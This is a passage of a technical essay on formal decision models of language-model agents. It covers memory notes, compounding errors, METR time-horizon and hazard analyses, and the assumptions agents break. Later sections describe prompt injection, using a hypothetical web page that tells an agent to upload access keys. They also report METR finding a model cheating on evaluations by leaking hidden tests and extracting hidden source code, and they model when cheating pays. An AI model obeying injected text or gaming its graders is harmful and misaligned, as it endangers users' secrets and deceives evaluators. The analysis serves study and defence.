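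Lidayan and colleagues tested whether deleting the history helps by comparing notes alone with notes added to the full history. Where untrained models did much worse with notes alone than with the full history, they generally also did worse than agents that had both. After training with belief grading in the code-breaking game, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with notes alone than with both. Kausik and colleagues compared notes alone with the original history and with no memory, but not with notes and history combined, so their gains could come from adding the notes, removing distracting text, or both.

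The case for keeping rival explanations with their probabilities also owes something to the theory, since it follows from the result that a look has no value to an agent that is already certain. Liao and colleagues store several candidate conclusions and raise the probability *p* of one whenever an observation supports it:

new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − strength of the evidence)

They report that their method had the best average results of the memory methods they compared on LoCoMo and ALFWorld. But their rule is only a rough substitute for Bayes' rule, because it treats every observation as independent. If the agent starts with *p* = 0.5 that a service has failed, and each timeout has a strength of 0.5, three timeouts raise *p* to 0.94, even if all three came from the same brief interruption. The agent could still become nearly certain of the wrong conclusion, which is the error they set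 out to prevent.

The theory also has consequences with no counterpart in a checklist, and none of these systems uses them. In the search for the date setting, the agent should give up after four failures at one price and after two at another. The exhaustion gate has fixed thresholds, so it halts a search at the same point whether a query costs a fraction of a cent or takes an hour of computing time. To use a stopping rule derived from the theory, a harness could estimate from past searches how often another query finds something new, multiply that by the value of an answer, and compare the result with the price of the query.

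The theory also indicates where the gate should fail. Kausik and colleagues tested it on questions about a corpus that stays the same, where repeating a query is wasteful. The agent repairing parse() may run the full test suite after each of three edits. Each run tests different code, but the commands are identical, and the outputs may be too if the same tests keep failing. A gate that looked only for repeated commands and familiar output would treat these runs as a loop and force the agent to submit. A detector like that of Luo and colleagues, which checks whether the recorded state of the world has returned to an earlier one, can tell the runs apart if the record includes the edits.

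## How failure grows with the length of a task

An agent that searches well and stops at the right moment can still fail on a long task, because it has more chances to make a mistake. If describing an agent's work as a series of decisions is useful, the description should help predict how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### From step accuracy to task length

The simplest prediction assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that steps are independent, and that any error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*, so the length an agent completes with probability *s* is

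*H*ₛ = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

| Step accuracy *p* | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task an agent has a 50% chance of finishing. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks small on a test of single steps, but it raises that length from 69 steps to 138, and the next doubling needs only another quarter of a point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that task length can keep growing exponentially while progress on short tests seems to stall. They take their assumptions from a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula alone supports neither optimism nor pessimism about long tasks, because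 the achievable length depends on how quickly the per-step accuracy *p* approaches 1.

The formula predicts that the 80% length divided by the 50% length is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.322, for every value of *p*. People can therefore test the formula without agreeing on whether a coding agent's step is a token, a command or a turn.

### Errors in unfamiliar states

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Ross and Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) for a learner that copies a teacher's actions. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step in situations that the teacher visits. Its first error may take it somewhere the teacher never went, where the training examples give no guidance, so in the worst case every later action is wrong too.

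An error at step *t* of a task with *T* steps can then lead to *T* − *t* + 1 wrong steps. The total of these losses, over all the steps at which the first error might occur, grows with ε*T*². With ε = 0.001, a learner that recovers at once makes 0.1 wrong steps on average in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. A learner that never recovers makes 4.9 in the shorter task and 18.8 in the longer one, nearly four times as many.

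The squared term applies to the number of wrong steps, not to the chance of a flawless run, which is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, for both learners. Getting lost after a mistake matters when the task gives partial credit or the agent could have repaired the mistake, but it makes no difference when a single mistake ruins the task.

A coding agent that learned only from expert repairs may have had no training example in which its own edit had just broken three functions. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a stronger model takes over partway through a weaker model's run, and the results suggest how much guidance such situations need. Five-turn takeovers trained a better household agent than single-turn ones, while on questions that require searching Wikipedia, the gains levelled off after two or three turns. Longer takeovers may help because demonstrating a recovery usually takes more than one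 turn, but they also supply more training text. Agents that learn by reward from their own runs already train on the states they reach, so the worst case is less relevant to them.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail on long tasks even when they don't have to plan or recall anything from training. They gave each model the knowledge it needed in a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. The model follows a plan supplied one word per turn, looking up each word's number and adding it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong.

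The models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. That corresponds, by the formula, to an average accuracy of about 95.5% a turn. At 99%, half of the runs would have gone 69 turns without a mistake.

Accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so *p* was not constant. Long contexts degrade performance on their own, so Sinha and colleagues edited the history to separate that effect from the effect of earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. More errors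 in the history lowered accuracy further, including for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes after reading its own.

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Training by reward may have made these models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or they may have approached each turn afresh because they no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, but their old reasoning stayed in the context. When the researchers deleted it, those models stopped reasoning, so the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

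Other remedies worked less well or less generally. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this is safe only because the latest total contains all the information required for the task. Asking the model to check its earlier work used up the context window in some models and introduced new arithmetic errors in others. Taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped.

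Reasoning also allowed models to do more within one turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once and asked only for the final total, large models without reasoning failed beyond six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. Under the simple formula, these lengths correspond to one error in about 9,750, 1,940 and 540 steps, respectively. All three models date from 2025. A model can in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so these tasks are not necessarily chains of dependent steps.

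Evidence for self-conditioning in ordinary agent work is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that about 48% in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. Their examples include an agent that kept rewording a search. But agents also loop when they lose track of what they have tried, as the previous section described, so the resemblance doesn't establish that self-conditioning caused these failures.

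### Whether a POMDP predicts self-conditioning

Keeping the running total is an easy decision problem. The prompt contains the whole state, which consists of the dictionary, the latest total and the next word. Earlier mistakes change the total but don't make the next addition harder. An optimal policy would therefore be just as accurate after ten wrong answers as after ten right ones.

The experiment therefore counts against the claim that agents behave like good solvers, at least for models that don't reason, but not against describing the task as a POMDP. A policy can depend on its history in any way, so the formalism allows self-conditioning but doesn't predict it. The formalism explains why a short window does no harm in this task, since the latest total is a sufficient statistic, but not why the window improves accuracy.

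A different hidden variable, how careful the writer is, would predict the effect. A model trained on text has learned to continue logs by many writers, some careful and some careless. Suppose that half of the writers make errors on 1% of turns and the other half on 20%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an error on the next turn is 3% after ten correct answers and nearly 20% if two of the ten answers were wrong instead. These are good forecasts of how such a log continues, but a model that writes the log by sampling from them will make errors at the predicted rates.

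Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the model as drifting towards a personality that makes errors. If so, training by reward should weaken the effect, because the reward doesn't depend on who seems to be writing, and the results with reasoning models are consistent with this. The account uses a hidden state and a belief about it, but the hidden state is the kind of author that produced the text, which isn't part of a POMDP of the task.

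### The half-life proposal

To test whether success falls with length in realistic work, researchers need a common unit for length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take on software and research tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing each one, which is a reason to expect something like the step formula.

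Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, meaning a constant chance of failing in each further minute of human work, given that it hasn't failed yet. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, which is now also a half-life. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks should complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

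METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take humans 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 15 minutes. If the hazard were constant, the 80% figure would be 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These seemed to fit about as well as METR's own curves while using one adjustable number per agent instead of two, but he didn't compare the fits formally.

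If the pattern held, it would suggest that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. Ord found a possible contrast in METR's results for people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but they managed more than 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes. The group may also have mixed people of different ability, which would have the same effect on the curve.

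### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR fits a log-logistic curve, which has a second adjustable number, β, for how steeply success falls:

*S*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Its 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times its 80% horizon. A constant hazard makes this ratio 3.1, and the table compares that with the ratios for several agents. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet row is METR's, as Ord reports it. The rows from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 come from curves that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted to METR's published runs, and their 80% horizons are calculated from the fitted slopes. These rows may therefore differ from METR's official figures.

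| Agent | 50% horizon, minutes | 80% horizon, minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 15 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 241 | 42 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 52 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 336 | 68 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 | 63 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 68 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 129 | 8.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 | 186 | at least 5.2 |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound on Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon, because its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), a weak source that repeats a social-media post.

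Every ratio is above 3.1, so agents fail more often on tasks well below their 50% horizon than a half-life would suggest. The highest ratios belong to three of the most capable agents. But in a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) points out that both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If an agent starts completing some two-day tasks, its curve flattens and crosses 80% at a shorter length, even if the agent does no worse on short tasks.

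The estimates have also become less stable as agents complete more of the tasks. Another note from METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The horizons can also change depending on how the analysis counts runs in which an agent cheated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

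Benchmark horizons also don't necessarily carry over to other work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He attributes the difference to messier work that no program can score as a clear success or failure.

### The case for falling hazards

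If an agent is most likely to fail early in a task, its success rate drops quickly at first and slowly later, which would widen the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* ÷ *c*)^κ)

Here *c* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, rises during a task if κ is greater than 1, and falls if κ is less than 1. Hamilton estimated a κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and 0.37 for people. The strongest models' values correspond to ratios between 6.6 and 3.5, roughly the range in the upper half of the table. Larger models failed less overall, but their κ was no lower.

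Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the half-life as a description of METR's data, since every model's κ was significantly below 1. In 2025 he had offered the constant hazard as a baseline that data might overturn, and had asked for this kind of test.

It is not yet clear which curve fits better. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's curve on 14 language models, and each fitted seven of them better. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but diverge outside that range. Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent completes 99 times in 100, is twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve. If METR's curve put that horizon at twenty minutes, the Weibull curve would put it at one minute. Hamilton estimates that detecting such differences on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000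 to 20,000 tasks.

### How different tasks imitate a falling hazard

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that hazards fall, because the short and long tasks are different tasks. For example, an agent might have a constant hazard within each task, but a half-life of eight hours on the half of the tasks that suit it and thirty minutes on the others.

| Length of task | Success on suitable tasks | Success on unsuitable tasks | Average | Constant hazard that matches the one-hour average |
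|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 1% |

The agent's reliability stays constant as it works, but its average success rate falls steeply with task length and then flattens, just as it would if the agent became more reliable. The rate flattens because the agent's successes on longer tasks come increasingly from suitable tasks, which account for almost all of its successes at eight hours.

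Ord had described this possibility in a footnote in 2025, before Hamilton's result changed his mind. Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with β of at most 1 is an average of constant-hazard curves. If the hazard can also change within each task, following a Weibull shape *k*, a given curve is compatible with every *k* from β upwards. With β = 0.8, the same curve could come from an agent whose hazard falls slightly (*k* = 0.8), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises quickly (*k* = 2) during each task.

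A Weibull fit has the same weakness. Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, and the fitted shape parameter κ was 0.53. Anyone using Hamilton's method would have read this as a strongly falling hazard. Hamilton's estimates therefore set a lower limit on κ within a task but cannot rule out a rising hazard. Hamilton had warned that length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in the data.

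Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent's hazard per human minute need not be constant, even if the agent fails at a constant rate per unit of difficulty.

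### Running the same task twice

Agreement between repeated runs of the same task shows how much tasks of a given length differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all equally hard and the agent completes half of them, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the others, both runs will succeed half the time.

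Running the same task twice can also show whether the hazard rises or falls during a run. In the example above, two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed 84% of the time if the task suits the agent and 6% if it doesn't, for an average of 45%. A single run on two-hour tasks has the same success rate because, with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one two-hour run, whatever the mixture of tasks.

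If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so a single run must last more than two hours to be as risky as two one-hour runs. If the hazard rises, a single run reaches that risk in less than two hours. Zhao's method measures the stretch, which is how many times longer a task must be for one run to be as risky as two runs of the original. The stretch equals 2^(1/*k*), so a stretch of 2 means a constant hazard, more than 2 a falling one, and less than 2 a rising one.

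Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases. The newer has 228 tasks and the older 170, with 155 in common, so the two releases are not independent tests. The table gives the stretch, converted from Zhao's estimates of 1/*k*, with its 95% interval. It covers the agents with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes and enough pairs of runs from different batches. A batch is a group of runs started close together.

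| Agent | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15 to 1.70) | |
| o3 | 1.31 (1.13 to 1.70) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.84) |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09 to 1.45) | 1.36 (1.17 to 1.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12 to 1.73) | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02 to 1.52) | |
| Claude 4 Opus | | 1.59 (1.29 to 2.28) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 1.43 (1.21 to 1.95) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 1.48 (1.21 to 2.07) |

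No interval here or in Zhao's other main analyses lies entirely above 2, so repeated runs give no evidence of a falling hazard. All five intervals in the older release and three of the five in the newer one lie entirely below 2. Taken at face value, these eight intervals indicate that the agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's second conclusion.

Merlet Echavarría found a similar pattern with four runs instead of two, in an analysis that Zhao cites. The 50% horizon for succeeding once was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for succeeding four times in a row, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times as long. Because this analysis uses the same data, it is more a check on the calculation than further evidence for the conclusion.

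### What the repeated runs leave open

The method assumes that two runs of a task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If a server fault spoils a whole batch, its runs will agree for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and the estimated stretch will be too low. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches, but a fault in the task itself, such as a broken download that persists for weeks, would still affect both runs.

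The estimates also assume that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which is doubtful because METR's short and long tasks come partly from different sources. They use a log-logistic curve for single runs and assume that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun doesn't distort the comparison.

In the newer release, the result depends on which tasks are included. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest agents had intervals wholly below 2. None did when he kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, or only those with estimated times, though some of this may be due to the smaller samples. Noise in the human times probably doesn't explain the low stretches, because ordinary random error would push the stretch up.

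Interpreting a low stretch as a hazard that rises within a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. This assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths. Long software tasks may be harder from the first minute because they involve larger repositories and vaguer instructions. In that case, failure would grow faster than human time even if the agent never deteriorated. Zhao leaves both interpretations open. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, so independent checks would be valuable.

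The running-total experiment avoids the last problem because a run of 100 turns contains a run of 50 turns on the same task. In that experiment, the hazard did rise for models without reasoning, and editing the history showed that their own errors were part of the cause. Adding errors made no difference for the reasoning models. Most of the agents in Zhao's table reason before they act, so this self-conditioning may not explain their low stretches. Testing whether it does would require real tasks cut off at several lengths, with repeated runs at each length and some deliberately inserted mistakes.

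### Recovery and the step model

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks. The step model is the best-specified candidate, and it is a useful baseline because it explains why small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in the length of task an agent can complete. It also makes two predictions that data can contradict, a ratio of 3.1 and a stretch of 2, whereas a POMDP with no further assumptions predicts neither number.

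When tasks vary in difficulty, the step model doesn't accurately summarize the whole collection, though it could still hold for each task separately. In the example, an engineer who knew only that an agent completes 58% of one-hour tasks would use the model to forecast 1% success on eight-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 25%. Running each task several times before fitting a curve would show that the tasks differ in difficulty.

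A more basic problem is the assumption that any error ruins the task, since agents can recover from errors. Suppose a coding agent has a 1% chance of breaking the code on each turn, and a 20% chance per turn of repairing it once it is broken. This is a Markov process with two states, working and broken. In a long run, the code is broken 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, of the time. The agent's chance of submitting working code is therefore about 95%, whether the run lasts 100 turns or 500. Without repairs, it would be 37% after 100 turns and under 1% after 500.

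Some errors cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in ten is irreversible, the agent has about a 0.1% chance per turn of losing the run for good, and its half-life is about 700 turns instead of 69. Over long tasks, the rate of irreversible errors matters more than step accuracy. An agent could lengthen its horizon by making a backup or running the full test suite, even if it made just as many mistakes.

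Unlike a single per-step accuracy, a formalism with states and transitions can express this difference, and it requires much less than a complete POMDP of a repository. If a harness ran the tests after every edit, its log would record when an agent broke something and when it repaired it. Engineers could then estimate the rates of breakage and repair and check whether they change as the run gets longer.

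## Assumptions that language-model agents break, and rival descriptions

To estimate how often an agent breaks and repairs its code, engineers have to assume that the tests measure what people want and that only the agent changes the repository. A POMDP makes these assumptions too. A POMDP solver's goal also doesn't change with its observations, and its actions don't depend on how the same facts are worded. Language-model agents can violate all of these conditions. Researchers can usually make the formalism fit again by adding what is missing to the state, but the larger model is harder to specify or solve, and sometimes it no longer rules out any behavior.

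### Instructions hidden in observations

In a POMDP, an observation can change what the agent believes but not what it is trying to achieve, because the reward function *R* is fixed. Suppose the coding agent opens a web page about date formats, and the page tells any AI agent that reads it to upload the repository's access keys. A POMDP solver would treat this instruction only as a fact about the page, but a language model reads it in the same window as the user's request and may act on it. Willison named this kind of attack *prompt injection* in 2022.

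*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, attributes the weakness to how language models process input: all of it becomes one sequence of tokens, and the models cannot mark some tokens as having more authority than others. OODA stands for "observe, orient, decide, act", a loop that an Air Force colonel devised for fighter pilots. An attacker needed a physical trick such as jamming to deceive a pilot's radar, but can deceive an agent by writing false text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything.

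One repair treats what the user wants as a hidden part of the state, so any text can be evidence about it. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants the keys uploaded. The stranger who wrote the web page knows nothing about this user, so the page is equally likely to contain the instruction whether or not the user wants the upload. By Bayes' rule, the probability stays at one in 10,000, and a solver would ignore the instruction without needing a special rule. It would still follow the repository's guide for contributors if the user had asked it to, because that request makes the guide evidence of what the user wants.

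The calculation works only if the agent can identify who wrote each piece of text. The harness often has this information, since it fetched the page, but it has no reliable way to pass it to the model. Schneier and Raghavan argue that attackers can copy any delimiter that separates data from instructions, and can claim any priority in a ranking of instructions. They add that a summary of the conversation will include the injected instruction, while clearing the history removes everything else too. A summary could therefore keep the attacker's instruction and drop the user's.

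They argue that a repaired agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. They offer no measurements, but the most practical defence fits their argument. A harness that blocks uploads of keys, whatever the model has read, is fast and secure but makes the agent less capable. It shrinks the set of actions *A* without fixing the agent's confusion about its goal, so it prevents only the harms that somebody anticipated.

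### A reward that depends on the scorer

A POMDP takes the reward as given. In June, METR (2026) found that it could not take the reward as given when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it ran in the same harness. It counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

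METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no runs left. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

The model and its logs were the same in each case, and only the scoring changed. Scoring a cheating run as 0 or 1 defines a reward function, but discarding it does not. If cheating runs are discarded, the score reflects only the runs in which the agent did not cheat, and those may be mostly on easier tasks.

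The formalism can explain this behaviour if we take the score as the reward. Suppose an agent that works honestly completes a task with probability *p*, and that cheating succeeds unless it is detected, which happens with probability *d* and gives a score of 0. Cheating then has the higher expected score whenever 1 − *d* is greater than *p*. With *d* = 0.6, the agent would work honestly on tasks that it can complete half the time and cheat on tasks that it can complete a tenth of the time. Cheating should therefore be concentrated in hard tasks, which are often long. The gaps that METR found among its long tasks are consistent with this, though it gives no cheating rates by task length.

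METR believes, but has not measured, that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. An agent that only maximized its score would respond to the wording only if it indicated a different chance of detection or a different score. If METR is right, the score alone probably doesn't explain the cheating.

A sequential decision model can account for cheating by including the grading program in the state and basing the reward on what people wanted, which is a solution obtained within the rules. Someone must then judge every suspicious run, and undetected cheating still counts as success.

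The reward is even less connected to agents that were not trained on it. Qi and colleagues write that the MDP and POMDP apply mainly to agents trained by reinforcement learning, and that some agents rely on prompting alone. As a claim about tasks, this is too narrow, because a benchmark can score any program. But for an agent that only follows a prompt, *R* is the scorer's standard, and there is less reason to expect the agent to pursue it.

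### Notes, instructions and subagents

In *Context on Context*, Manheim describes how agents now write notes for themselves to use later, rewrite their own instructions, and start subagents with directions about which files to load. He calls the environment "a latent future context window", because any file an agent changes may later become part of its input. This makes it harder to say where the agent stops and the environment begins.

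One fix is to treat notes as part of the environment, so that writing one is an action, reading one is an observation, and the harness can log the file. But how much a note reveals depends on the agent that wrote it. Suppose the coding agent's repairs work 60% of the time. At the end of a session, it writes "all tests pass" 90% of the time when this is true and 30% of the time when it is false. A new session that reads the note should be 82% confident in the repair. If further training reduces the 30% to 5%, a new session should be 96% confident after reading the same note. An agent with its full history wouldn't need this calculation, because it could see which tests it had run. Without that history, a correct belief depends on the agent's own behavior as well as on *T* and *O*.

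Instruction files are more awkward because they often contain the goal. Suppose a file contains an instruction to run the full test suite before submitting, and the agent deletes that line while tidying up. If only the weights count as the agent, the deletion changes its future input but not its policy. If the harness and its files count too, the agent has modified itself. In either case, the user still wants the tests run, so the reward hasn't changed, but later sessions have no record of the requirement.

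Treating a subagent as a tool can make the environment depend on the policy. If the coding agent delegates the three broken functions to such a subagent, the transition function *T* includes a language model. When the same model runs both the agent and the subagent, training it changes *T* as well as the policy, whereas an ordinary MDP assumes that *T* stays fixed while the agent learns.

This also affects how to read test results. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone, and one part of the benchmark replaces apps with subagents that the main agent has to message. In the paper's evaluation, the same model plays the main agent and the subagents, so a higher score could mean better delegation or better subagents. Keeping the subagents fixed while changing the main agent would separate these explanations. One could instead count the subagents as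 part of the agent, which keeps *T* fixed, but a single action may then include hours of work by several models.

### A world that changes while the agent thinks

An ordinary MDP assumes the world stays the same while the agent chooses an action. This is true when the agent repairs parse(), because the repository doesn't change however long the model reasons. It would be wrong for an agent managing a server whose disk is filling up.

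Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the standard repair. In their model, the agent sees the state *s*ₜ and starts choosing, while the world moves on under the action *a*ₜ that the agent chose earlier. The new choice takes effect one step later. The state alone no longer predicts what comes next, so they replace it with a pair:

*x*ₜ = (*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and *a*ₜ₊₁ is the action the agent has just chosen

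They prove that a policy produces the same process whether it takes turns with this enlarged MDP or acts in the original world in real time. Learning is slower in the enlarged MDP, however, because a new action affects neither the next state of the world nor the next reward. A method that estimates the value of actions therefore needs two updates to learn an effect that previously needed one. In their experiments, Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for robot control, did worse on the enlarged problem than on the ordinary one, so they designed a new algorithm to make up for this.

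Ramstedt and Pal's theorem gives the agent exactly one time step to choose each action, but a language model may write ten tokens or ten thousand before it acts. They note that a slower policy would have to work in stages that each fit into one step. A language model's action would then be whatever it writes between two changes in the environment, even if that is half a sentence of reasoning and no command.

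Experiments with language models show how much it matters to assume that the environment waits while the agent thinks. For *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that advance after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has finished. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 when it had 4,000. It kept carrying out plans for positions that no longer existed. An agent restricted to short answers responded in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues then ran a slow and a fast model in parallel and let the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. This combination scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 in the hardest games.

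Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, changed the training instead. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to play Frogger and Snake, adding three changes in turn. First, they trained it in games that keep moving while it reasons. Then they inserted each new game state into the model's context as soon as it occurred, even mid-reasoning. Finally, they started training with 1,600 tokens per step and gradually reduced the number. The table gives the reward in Snake, first on the kinds of task used in training and then on a new kind.

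| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 | New task, 200 | New task, 100 | New task, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the agent | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| New states appear during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Time pressure rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

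The second change gives the policy an observation at every step of the world, as the repaired formalism requires, instead of one per completed action. It helped a great deal at 200 tokens per step on the familiar kinds of task, but at most slightly at 100 and 50. At those two speeds, most of the improvement came from training in a game that keeps moving, and the gradual rise in pressure added most of the rest, though it added only 0.03 on the new task at 50 tokens. Each row builds on the one above, so the table doesn't show what the gradual schedule would achieve on its own. The comparison is otherwise fair by the third test of usefulness, since every row uses the same model and training settings, but the evidence comes from one small model and simple games.

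In Froger and colleagues' benchmark, simulated time passes while a model generates text. One task is to message several colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks. Slow reasoning is a plausible cause, though keeping track of deadlines is a separate skill. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) lets a model write its answer while it is still thinking, which requires no training and cut the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 80.

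### Other people and agents who choose

According to Qi and colleagues, an MDP no longer suffices when several agents interact, and the right model is a Markov game. A Markov game extends an MDP by letting the next state depend on every agent's actions and giving each agent its own reward function. But a game isn't needed if the other agent follows a fixed rule, even one that reacts to what our agent does, because the rule can go into *T* and the other agent's memory into the hidden state.

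Some benchmarks treat other agents as part of the environment. In one of the games of Wen and colleagues, the partner follows a script. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, says that the benchmark embeds other agents in the environment instead of treating them as the main agent's equals. These agents act only when the main agent calls on them, and then they report back.

Manheim describes using two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on the same code base. When one changes a file, the other still has the old text in its context. Neither agent is trying to outwit the other, so a POMDP in which files sometimes change by themselves is an adequate model of the problem, and version control can detect the conflicts.

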